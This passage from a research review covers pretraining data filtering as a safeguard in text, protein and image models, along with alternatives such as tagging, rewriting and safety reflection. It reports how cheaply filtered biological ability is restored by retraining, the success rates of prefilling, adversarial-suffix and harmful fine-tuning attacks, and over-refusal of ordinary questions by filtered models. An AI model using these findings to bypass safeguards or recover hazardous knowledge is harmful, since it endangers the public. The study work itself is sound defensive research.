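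Token filtering did less damage to a model's biology ability than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. This advantage grew as the researchers increased model size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained on document-filtered data predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. With token removal, the model did about as badly as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

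The 7,000-fold estimate is impressive but probably less precise than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the models the researchers trained. If training data grew in proportion to model size, their largest model used about 900 times as much compute as their smallest, so an unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any they trained.

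On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing, but their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall. On common health questions, the model trained with token removal was correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Token removal also made the lost knowledge harder to restore. At 1.8 billion parameters, retraining took 13 times as many tokens as it took to undo a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Loss masking required 3 times as many tokens as unlearning, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. However, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining compute with every method, though this share fell more slowly for filtered models than for unlearned ones.

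Some researchers worry that a model without dangerous knowledge can't recognise a dangerous request. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but did not refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

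The researchers think this happens because a model can learn to refuse whenever it encounters words it was never trained to predict, which is a cruder skill than understanding the subject. Internal tests supported this explanation. The filtered models could still separate medical from non-medical text, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one but refuse the other would probably need to leave more of the subject in the training data.

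### Mistakes and scale

Every filter makes mistakes, and Rathi and Radford measured the effect of these mistakes by deliberately flipping some of the classifier's labels. When the labels were fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspicious. This reduces general ability somewhat, but a large model can usually learn enough from the harmless text that remains. Token classifiers were also less affected by crude training labels than document classifiers were.

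Filtering may eventually become less effective as models grow, though. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or work it out from harmless material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists both possibilities as unresolved. Rathi and Radford saw no such decline, but their largest model is much smaller than today's leading ones, and they call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters.

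Filtering also withholds the knowledge from everyone who uses the model, including doctors and vaccine researchers. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason and has developed a method that confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses) to a removable part of the weights. A company could then offer the full model to approved users and a reduced one to the public. *DETER* (2026) reports that a related technique, SGTM, can outperform filtering when the labels are imperfect. Rathi and Radford suggest a simpler approach of training a filtered model and later adding the missing material to a restricted copy.

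### Protein models and the 80-dollar repair

Protein language models learn by filling in hidden parts of sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Biologists can then use the models to predict things like the effect of a mutation. Some developers already leave virus data out of open biological models as a precaution. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions tested how well this works and how long the effect lasts.

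The researchers trained versions of the ESM-2 model with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. Their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect on viral proteins increased with model size. The unfiltered model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins became more accurate with size, and their correlation with laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest versions. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, it rose by only 0.071. For non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

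Filtered models improved as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. In the basic fill-in-the-gap task, a single family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the measured loss, and the results for many other families were small or uncertain. The average therefore makes the filter's effect look more even than it was.

The safeguard was easy to reverse. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the missing data, performance on the fill-in task returned to the unfiltered level. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, which costs $47 to $79 at a rental price of $4 an hour. The retraining also made the model slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

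Even training on harmless, permitted data restored a modest part of the ability that the filter was meant to prevent. After the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone, its average correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, still well below that of an unfiltered model with the same additional training.

Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* had found that further training can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some biological models. The protein study adds matched unfiltered models, which make it possible to tell when a filtered model has fully regained that knowledge.

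### Why the text models seemed more durable

O'Brien and colleagues describe their text models as resistant to tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "not durable". Their measurements differ less than these descriptions suggest.

| | Text models (O'Brien and colleagues) | Largest protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
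| Further training | 305 million tokens, the longest test | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, for full recovery |
| Further training as a share of pretraining | 0.06% | 0.25 to 0.4% |
| Estimated computing cost | About $50 | $47 to $79 |

The $50 is an estimate by Maiwald and colleagues, who treat the longest Deep Ignorance test as enough to restore the lost performance. It assumes that the 17 hours on two chips that O'Brien and colleagues reported covered all four of their training runs. If each run took that long, the cost would be about $170, which is still trivial. Token counts are harder to compare, because a protein token is a single amino acid and a text token is often a whole word. But nothing in the table suggests that the text models were much more expensive to repair.

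Much of the disagreement comes from the teams' different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with post-training safeguards that fail after a few hundred steps, and by that standard 10,000 steps is a large improvement. Maiwald and colleagues asked whether the price would stop someone with modest resources, and $80 clearly wouldn't.

Data is also easier to get for protein models than for text models. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases, in a form that a model can use directly. Useful text on a dangerous subject is scattered and varies in quality, and finding it takes expertise that many would-be attackers lack. The computing estimates leave out the work of collecting data for both kinds of model. This work may be the main obstacle for text models, although nobody has measured how large it is.

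Larger models might cost more to restore. Restoring the protein model with 650 million parameters cost about $15, and restoring the one with 3 billion cost three to six times as much. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a protein model with 300 billion parameters would cost $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter some individuals but not a well-funded group. This projection is weak because it is based on only two model sizes.

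The evidence on larger models also conflicts. As models got bigger, recovery took a growing share of pretraining in protein models but a shrinking share in Rathi and Radford's text models. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data. Recovery in their larger models was therefore measured against much more pretraining.

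Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers of biological models may also need to restrict access to the models or to the data. In their medium-sized model, removing some virus families from the training data had little effect on performance for the others, so withholding a few sensitive datasets could limit specific abilities without harming the rest of the field. Withholding would work best for data not yet published.

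## Filtering out violent, hateful and sexual content

Filtering kept small models from learning much of the weapons-related biology, at least until someone trained them on it. The results for abusive and sexual content are more mixed. One experiment suggests that a model can end up less toxic if its developers leave some abusive content in the training data.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering toxic text made models produce less unsafe output but lowered their scores on standard tests, according to Stranisci and colleagues. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues add that the filtered models were worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. They wanted to know whether filtering still looks worthwhile after post-training.

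### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each model on 20 to 26 billion tokens and ran every mix twice from different random starting points.

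They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was telling them in the prompt to be respectful. They also used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and steering. The steering pushed the model's activity away from the directions for toxic text in 30 of its 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words.

Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the output from 0 to 100. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts and from Toxigen, whose toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means the treatment did more damage.

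| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
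| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After each treatment it was the less toxic of the two, though supervised fine-tuning made only a small difference. DPO hardly changed the clean model's Toxigen score but cut the 4chan model's from 49.5 to 27.5.

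The 2.6 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a loss of 3.23 means the model had become much worse at ordinary text. Weak steering is a better example, because it brought the 4chan model to 16.3 on Toxigen with almost no damage to its general ability. Strong steering brought the clean model only to 19.8 and did more damage.

Adding 4chan text reduced toxicity only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, the lowest Toxigen score was 26.9, at 15%.

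### Why exposure might help

Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on more abusive text represents toxicity more separately from other ideas, so post-training can suppress it without changing much else.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that a language model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions. The directions for different concepts therefore overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

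Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j other than i

Here vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction that represents concept i. The value is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If two concepts overlap by 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from the first also moves it 0.8 units along the direction of the second. A developer who steers a model away from abuse might also steer it away from politics, for example.

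Li and colleagues first tested this in a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. When some of the patterns were rare in the training data, their entanglement was high. As they added more examples of the rare patterns, that entanglement fell towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8.

Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head in the Olmo models. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and steering uses only the best heads. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers didn't change the entanglement of toxicity on its own and check whether DPO then worked better.

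Another possible explanation is that 4chan posts have a recognisable style, so a model trained on C4 and 4chan can learn to treat them as two kinds of writing. Post-training in the style of a polite assistant might then move the model away from everything that resembles 4chan. This may not work as well for the toxic pages already in C4, which look much more like the harmless pages around them. Repeating the experiment with toxic pages from ordinary websites would help distinguish between the two explanations.

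### What small models and one scorer can establish

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they claim to give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. In their conclusion, they are more careful and treat the choice of training data as an empirical question.

One problem is that they added toxic text to C4 but never removed any. They describe C4 as almost purely non-toxic, but Mendu and colleagues found that 2.1% of its pages were toxic, so even the "clean" model was trained on a fair amount of toxic text. The experiment doesn't show what happens between 2% and zero, which a developer deciding whether to filter C4 needs to know.

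The models were also small. They scored between 31 and 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Larger models represent concepts in more dimensions, so toxicity might already overlap less with other concepts, and adding abusive text to the training data might help less. Li and colleagues trained only one size of model, so they did not test this.

Perspective API scores are weak evidence for a claim like this. The tool detected only 51% of the toxic web pages in a set that Mendu and colleagues labelled by hand, and 55% of the toxic texts in a separate set of short texts from OpenAI. These misses matter if they affect one model more than the other. For example, DPO could have trained the 4chan model to avoid slurs but still insinuate the same things, in which case Perspective API would overstate the improvement. The gap after DPO is large enough that some of it is probably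 real, and a second scorer or human readers could establish how much.

The result also depends on the post-training staying in place. Anyone who removes it from a downloadable model gets something like the first row of the table, where the 4chan model is worse. Li and colleagues tested an attack that searches for text to add to a harmful prompt so that the model complies. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of prompts for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, the figures were 46% and 38.5%. They used only 200 prompts, so the gap with strong steering could be chance, and they did not report trying to undo the safeguards by further training.

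The experiment gives a company that controls its own model a good reason to measure toxicity after post-training before it pays for an aggressive filter, but it doesn't justify buying more 4chan data.

### Image models with no flagged images

Image models offer a more direct test of removal. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on collections with different shares of unsafe images. Their main collection had 7.94 million images, all produced by other image models. The LlavaGuard classifier flagged 1.2% of them as unsafe under nine categories, including violence, nudity, hate and self-harm.

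They trained one model on data with every flagged image removed, and others on data with copies of flagged images added. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to draw out unsafe content.

| Flagged images in training (%) | Unsafe output, all prompts (%) | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts (%) | Unsafe output, safe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
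| 1.2 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| 5.0 | 25.5 | 28.2 | 1.0 |
| 9.6 | 26.4 | 29.2 | 0.5 |

Filtering clearly helped, but removing all the flagged images from the original collection reduced unsafe output on adversarial prompts by only about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

The experiment also tested whether the share or the amount of harmful data matters more. Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 flagged images into a collection of one million, where they made up 9.6%. Unsafe output rose from 20.6 to 26.2%. With a 1.2% share, collections of one million and eight million gave similar results. All these models trained for the same number of steps, so those with a higher share were also trained on flagged images more often. To separate the effect of share from that of repetition, the researchers trained a model with a 0.6% share for twice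 as long, and its unsafe output barely changed. For images, then, the share seems to matter more than the amount, unlike what earlier research suggests about memorising facts.

After filtering, 16.6% of output was still unsafe. LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection using only images that four classifiers all rated safe. Unsafe output fell to 13.6%. They also tried 1.5 million real photographs and other web images that had passed LlavaGuard, in case machine-made images were the problem, and unsafe output rose to 23.1%.

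Part of the remaining risk comes from the text encoder, a separate pretrained component that turns the prompt into numbers. Replacing it with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings reduced unsafe output to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the image model's ability to combine harmless things. For example, a model that can draw a person, a knife and red paint can draw a stabbing even if its training data contained no photographs of one.

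The four classifiers' estimates for the fully filtered model ranged from 9.2 to 19.3%. By all four estimates, filtering lowered the rate, but not to near zero.

Some of the benefit also disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers had rated safe. The filtered model's unsafe output rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, which is more than the unfiltered model had produced before fine-tuning. Unsafe output from the other large-scale models rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points, so the filtered model remained safer, but by a smaller margin. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, and that realistic violence is easier to recognise as violent. If so, part of the increase reflects more realistic images rather than a greater tendency to produce harmful ones.

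### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues proposed their distinction between knowledge and propensities to explain results like these. Their own biology filter had worked, but Li and colleagues had found advantages in keeping toxic text. The filtered models in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025), covered in the next section, had also sometimes been easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it, but that this doesn't apply to precise facts.

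Their evidence on propensities is thinner than their evidence on knowledge. The attack results from Li and colleagues are too close to be strong evidence. O'Brien and colleagues also ran their own tests on models from *Safety Pretraining*, and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Those models also remained vulnerable to prompts containing examples of bad behaviour for them to imitate.

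The image experiment gives the hypothesis some independent support. Across the seven training collections, nudity and sexual content in the output closely followed the share of flagged images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a model has to learn what a naked body looks like to draw one, but can produce a hateful image by combining ordinary things. They also tested 17 public image models released since 2022 and found that nudity had stayed roughly level while self-harm had increased. Filtering mainly for nudity would produce that pattern.

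Other results show that training data does affect propensities. The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one before treatment, and the GPT-2 experiments described earlier found a large difference between further training on toxic documents and on non-toxic ones. Pretraining can also strengthen good tendencies. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that refusals eroded less in later training when the last part of pretraining used a safety corpus. A more defensible version of the hypothesis is therefore that removing toxic text makes a model less abusive by default but still able to be abusive, because the words and grammar it would need are everywhere.

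The boundary between the two is also unclear. The coded phrases antisemites use are precise knowledge, and a model needs to know them both to write antisemitic propaganda and to recognise it. A developer could probably remove much of this knowledge by filtering extremist sites, but the model would then be worse at moderating content. A fair test of the hypothesis would apply each kind of filter to the same corpus and put the resulting models through the same attacks.

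### How many flagged pages are harmless

Even a developer who wants all toxic text removed has to accept a filter's mistakes. As with the biology filter, precision on a test set can greatly overstate precision on the web, where toxic pages are much rarer.

Mendu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 491 pages. Their counts for the five harms add up to 167 toxic pages, if each page had only one toxic label. GPT-4o's recall was 79%, so it caught about 132 of them. Its precision was 87%, so it flagged about 152 pages in total, of which about 20 were false alarms. The other 324 pages were not toxic, so the false-positive rate was roughly 6.1%.

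Now apply the same error rates to a million web pages, of which 2% are toxic.

| | Toxic pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15,800 | 59,600 |
| Not flagged | 4,200 | 920,400 |

The filter flags 75,400 pages, of which 15,800 are toxic, so its precision has fallen from 87% to 21%. It judges individual pages as well as before, but with 49 harmless pages for every toxic one, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are toxic pages.

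The real figure is very likely higher than 21%. Mendu and colleagues chose most of their test pages from about 50,000 that a deliberately broad search of a million pages had flagged as possibly harmful. The harmless pages in the test therefore included many hard cases, such as news reports about hate crimes. Most web pages are easier to classify, and GPT-4o is unlikely to label a sofa advertisement as harmful.

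The C4 results confirm this. GPT-4o labelled only 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic, so even if all those labels were wrong, its false-positive rate there could hardly exceed 2.1%. If 2% of C4 is toxic and recall is still 79%, then 15,800 of the roughly 21,000 pages flagged per million are toxic, which gives a precision of 75%. This is an estimate, because nobody has checked those labels by hand, but it is probably much closer to the true precision for C4 than 21%.

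Few developers would run GPT-4o over trillions of tokens. Mendu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, HarmFormer, to imitate GPT-4o's labels. Of the pages HarmFormer flagged for toxic hate and violence, 59% had that label from GPT-4o, and HarmFormer found 44% of all the pages GPT-4o had labeled that way. These percentages don't account for GPT-4o's own mistakes.

Developers can also choose to accept more false alarms. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company set its filters to catch as many violent and sexual images as possible. OpenAI reasoned that teaching a model something later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the training images, most of which broke no rule.

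### Whose pages the filters remove

A filter's false alarms affect some groups more than others. To check its filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version already produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered version produced images of men almost exclusively.

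The captions showed a possible cause, since filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised ways more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. The imbalance in the data would be enough to produce the effect even with a perfect classifier.

OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It trained a simple classifier to predict whether an image came from the full or the filtered collection, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the full collection, images like it were four times as common there as in the filtered one (0.8/0.2), so the image counted four times in training. After this correction, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values. The method can restore the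 balance between men and women but not the variety lost with the deleted images. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made the filters less strict for that later model, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

Text filters have a similar bias. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of them on samples of Common Crawl and counted how often each removed a mention of a real person. The obscenity list behind C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, and none of them removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women from the same part of the world.

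Not all of these removals are mistakes. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, and a developer may have good reasons to exclude pornography. But removing sentences about them still leaves fewer mentions of women in the data, and the filter doesn't replace them.

Filters for quality had the opposite bias and were poor at removing abuse. One that favoured text like that on pages linked in popular Reddit posts removed 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters flagged as toxic. Only 36% of the sentences flagged by one popular toxicity classifier were also flagged by another, so the choice of filter affects which harmful text stays in the data.

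Stranisci and colleagues later compared how often filters flagged sentences that mentioned different groups. They included only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text. Within that set, the obscenity list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. A list of racial and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, because it contained no slurs aimed at transgender people. Using both lists would therefore remove ordinary writing by transgender people and still miss abuse of them.

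The two annotators in that audit most often gave practical information as their reason for keeping a sentence, followed by political viewpoints. One filter had flagged practical information about how doctors examine a wart. The annotators saw some advertisements for sex work as degrading, and others as part of the little material that represents sex workers at all. Better classifiers would not settle whether to keep such advertisements, because that depends on what the training data is for.

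These losses can affect safety as well as fairness, because removing harmless writing about a group can make hostile continuations more likely, as in the earlier worked example.

### The same filters in a censor's hands

A filter will remove whatever content its owner specifies. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that researchers have paid too little attention to this. They define a use as harmful censorship or manipulation if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

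Ball and Hackemann cite 2024 reporting that Chinese companies already remove politically "problematic" material from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has worked on a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models. Ball and Hackemann also cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese. This is probably because state censorship had shaped the Chinese text available for training, so the developers may have imported the censorship unintentionally.

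Censoring a model by filtering its pretraining data requires access to the training process and enough computing power to train from scratch, while adding a hidden instruction to a finished chatbot requires almost no resources. But a user can sometimes talk a chatbot out of an instruction, and no prompt can recover a fact that the model never learned. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about precise knowledge, filtering would suit a government that wants to erase a little-documented massacre better than one that wants a model to sound loyal. A user who already knew about the massacre could still paste in an account of it, as in the biology experiments.

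Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that they exaggerate the danger because governments can already ban foreign models, as China does, and European law prohibits some forms of manipulation. They answer that laws help only where courts are independent and the state is willing to enforce them, and that the US constitution might even protect a company that slants its own model. They also reject the opposite view, that alignment research should stop because adults are entitled to the information they ask for. Their reason is that models without safeguards have already been linked to suicides and could help criminals.

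Stopping research on toxicity filters probably wouldn't hinder censors much, because they have used keyword lists for decades. More accurate classifiers are a bigger concern, because they can recognise a viewpoint however someone words it. Ball and Hackemann recommend independent audits, standard tests for suppressed information and competition between models, so that people can compare what different models leave out.

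Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish their filters' word lists and how often the filters flag different groups. This would help outsiders find both careless mistakes and political filtering, although a government that censors deliberately is unlikely to cooperate. Even companies with no such aim are disclosing less. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers describe their filters in less detail now than they did a few years ago.

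## Labelling, rewriting and adding documents instead of removing them

Filters remove useful text along with harmful text, and the 4chan experiment suggests that training a model on some abusive text can make it easier to correct later. Some researchers therefore keep the harmful text, or a rewritten version of it, and try to change what a model learns from it.

### Tagging sentences as good or bad

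The simplest approach is to mark the bad text as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split each training document into sentences and ran an automatic scorer over them. They put a "good" tag in front of every sentence that scored at or above a threshold, and a "bad" tag in front of every other sentence. The model then trained on the tagged text in the usual way. This method, conditional training, maximises

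log p(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ) = Σ log p(cᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) + Σ log p(xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

where xᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ is its tag. The first sum rewards the model for predicting which tag comes next, and the second for predicting a sentence once the tag is known. To use the model, the developer puts the good tag at the start and lets it write.

Bad sentences still count in the second sum, so the model learns grammar, facts and vocabulary from them, but it learns to predict them after the bad tag. In the earlier worked example, a filter that removed 79% of hostile documents cut the chance of a hostile continuation from 67% to 30%. If a scorer instead tagged 79% of hostile continuations as bad and never mistagged a harmless one, an ideal model would produce a hostile continuation 30% of the time after the good tag and every time after the bad one.

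In theory, tagging makes a model no safer than filtering does. Its advantage is that the model still learns from the bad text, but this also means that anyone who can choose the tag can get the model to produce such text. Tagging is therefore a poor way to handle dangerous knowledge in a model that people can download.

Tagging reduced toxicity more than filtering did when Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the models' text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with tags, a method called conditional training. Filtering also lowered accuracy on a reading test, which tagging did not. Part of the difference may come from how they filtered. They tagged single sentences but removed only whole documents with a poor average score, so isolated insults in mild documents stayed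 in the data.

The same scorer assigned the tags and graded the results, so any abuse it couldn't recognise was missed both times. Korbak and colleagues also had another model search for prompts that would draw out toxic text. Conditional training made models much more resistant to these prompts than ordinary training did, but toxicity was still rising after ten rounds of search.

### Rewriting unsafe pages and adding refusals

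*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines tags with rewritten and added documents. GPT-4o-mini first rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Two classifiers that were cheaper to run then rated the whole corpus, and each page received the higher of its two scores. Using the higher score catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones, which matters less when flagged pages are rewritten rather than deleted.

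Llama 3.1 rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the information and explaining what was wrong or dangerous. One original was a web page offering a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a photo caption and an invitation to join the conversation. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynching was a painful part of the country's history and involved racism. The full collection of rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens, in a dozen formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures.

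The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then rewrote these conversations as articles with a moral lesson, because a model might otherwise associate the lesson only with chat.

Finally, they inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text. They used the tag in a search procedure called SafeBeam, which keeps several possible continuations as the model writes and discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

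After instruction tuning with some safety examples, nearly all of the 1.7-billion-parameter models refused harmful requests, so Maini and colleagues could not use that test to tell them apart. They fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems and tested again. Such fine-tuning often weakens safety training, even though the problems are harmless.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning (%) |
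|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8 |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| With refusals as well | 25.1 |
| With moral articles as well | 20.0 |
| With warning tags as well | about 8 |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worst. Maini and colleagues think it had never encountered unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them. They may be right, but the filter was very strict. It kept only pages that scored 0, which removed a lot of sensitive but legitimate writing, including much of what Mendu and colleagues would call topical. The result is therefore evidence against removing every page that mentions something unpleasant, but much weaker evidence against a filter that removes recruitment tracts and keeps the news.

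The steps also came in a fixed order, so the table can't show how much the moral articles would have achieved without the refusals. Llama 3.1 already had safety training when it wrote the new material, so the small models were partly learning to copy a larger model's safety-trained behaviour. Still, the gains are large, and the timing of the tags clearly mattered. When the researchers introduced the warning tag only during instruction tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, nearly four times as many as with tags throughout. The safety-pretrained model refused no more often than the ordinary one on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

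### Harmful answers from safe data

Filtering and rewriting both depend on the assumption that a model trained on safe text will be safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026) tests this assumption in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where the researchers could control every sentence. A training document might state that drug B leads to heart failure, which is useful to anyone who wants to avoid heart failure. The only harmful text in this world goes in the other direction, from an effect such as heart failure to a drug that will cause it.

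The researchers removed all the harmful text and trained a small model on the rest. After post-training, the model refused direct harmful requests. However, a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue, succeeded 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of harmful requests succeeded after harmless fine-tuning. The model had apparently learned to reverse the facts it was trained on, inferring the drug from the outcome. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings was even less effective, with attack success rates of 43.0% and 62.0%, probably because a warning still connects the drug to the outcome. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

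The rule for what counts as harmful is crude, since pharmacists have good reasons to ask which drugs cause heart failure. But the problem probably also occurs outside artificial worlds, since the filtered image models also seemed to combine harmless things into harmful ones.

The researchers' answer is Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, had a small classifier label each one, and inserted the label directly after the segment. If the label was "unsafe", they added the type of harm and a signal to stop writing. The main difference from conditional training is that Korbak and colleagues put their tag before a sentence to guide what the model writes, whereas this label comes afterwards and trains the model to check what it has just written. The randomly placed warning tags in *Safety Pretraining* do neither reliably, since one may appear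 before the unsafe passage begins.

In the artificial world, this lowered the two success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions. The researchers then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, including reflections in both pretraining and post-training. This model recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for a model that had learned to write reflections only in post-training. It also raised slightly more false alarms.

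It also withstood deliberately harmful fine-tuning, after which only 7% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with more than 75% for an ordinary model and for the one from *Safety Pretraining*. However, these tests assume that a company controls the fine-tuning, mixes about 30 of its own safety examples into the customer's data, and starts each of the model's answers with the opening of a reflection. Without those last two measures, harmful requests succeeded 79.5% of the time. Like tagging, reflection can protect a model that stays on a company's servers, but it does little for one that anyone can download and retrain.

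### When to start

All of these methods change the whole pretraining corpus, which is expensive. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* examines whether a developer could start using them later in training. Its researchers, several of whom had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, trained four models on 600 billion tokens. Three switched to the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, with only safe pages before that point. The fourth used only safe pages throughout.

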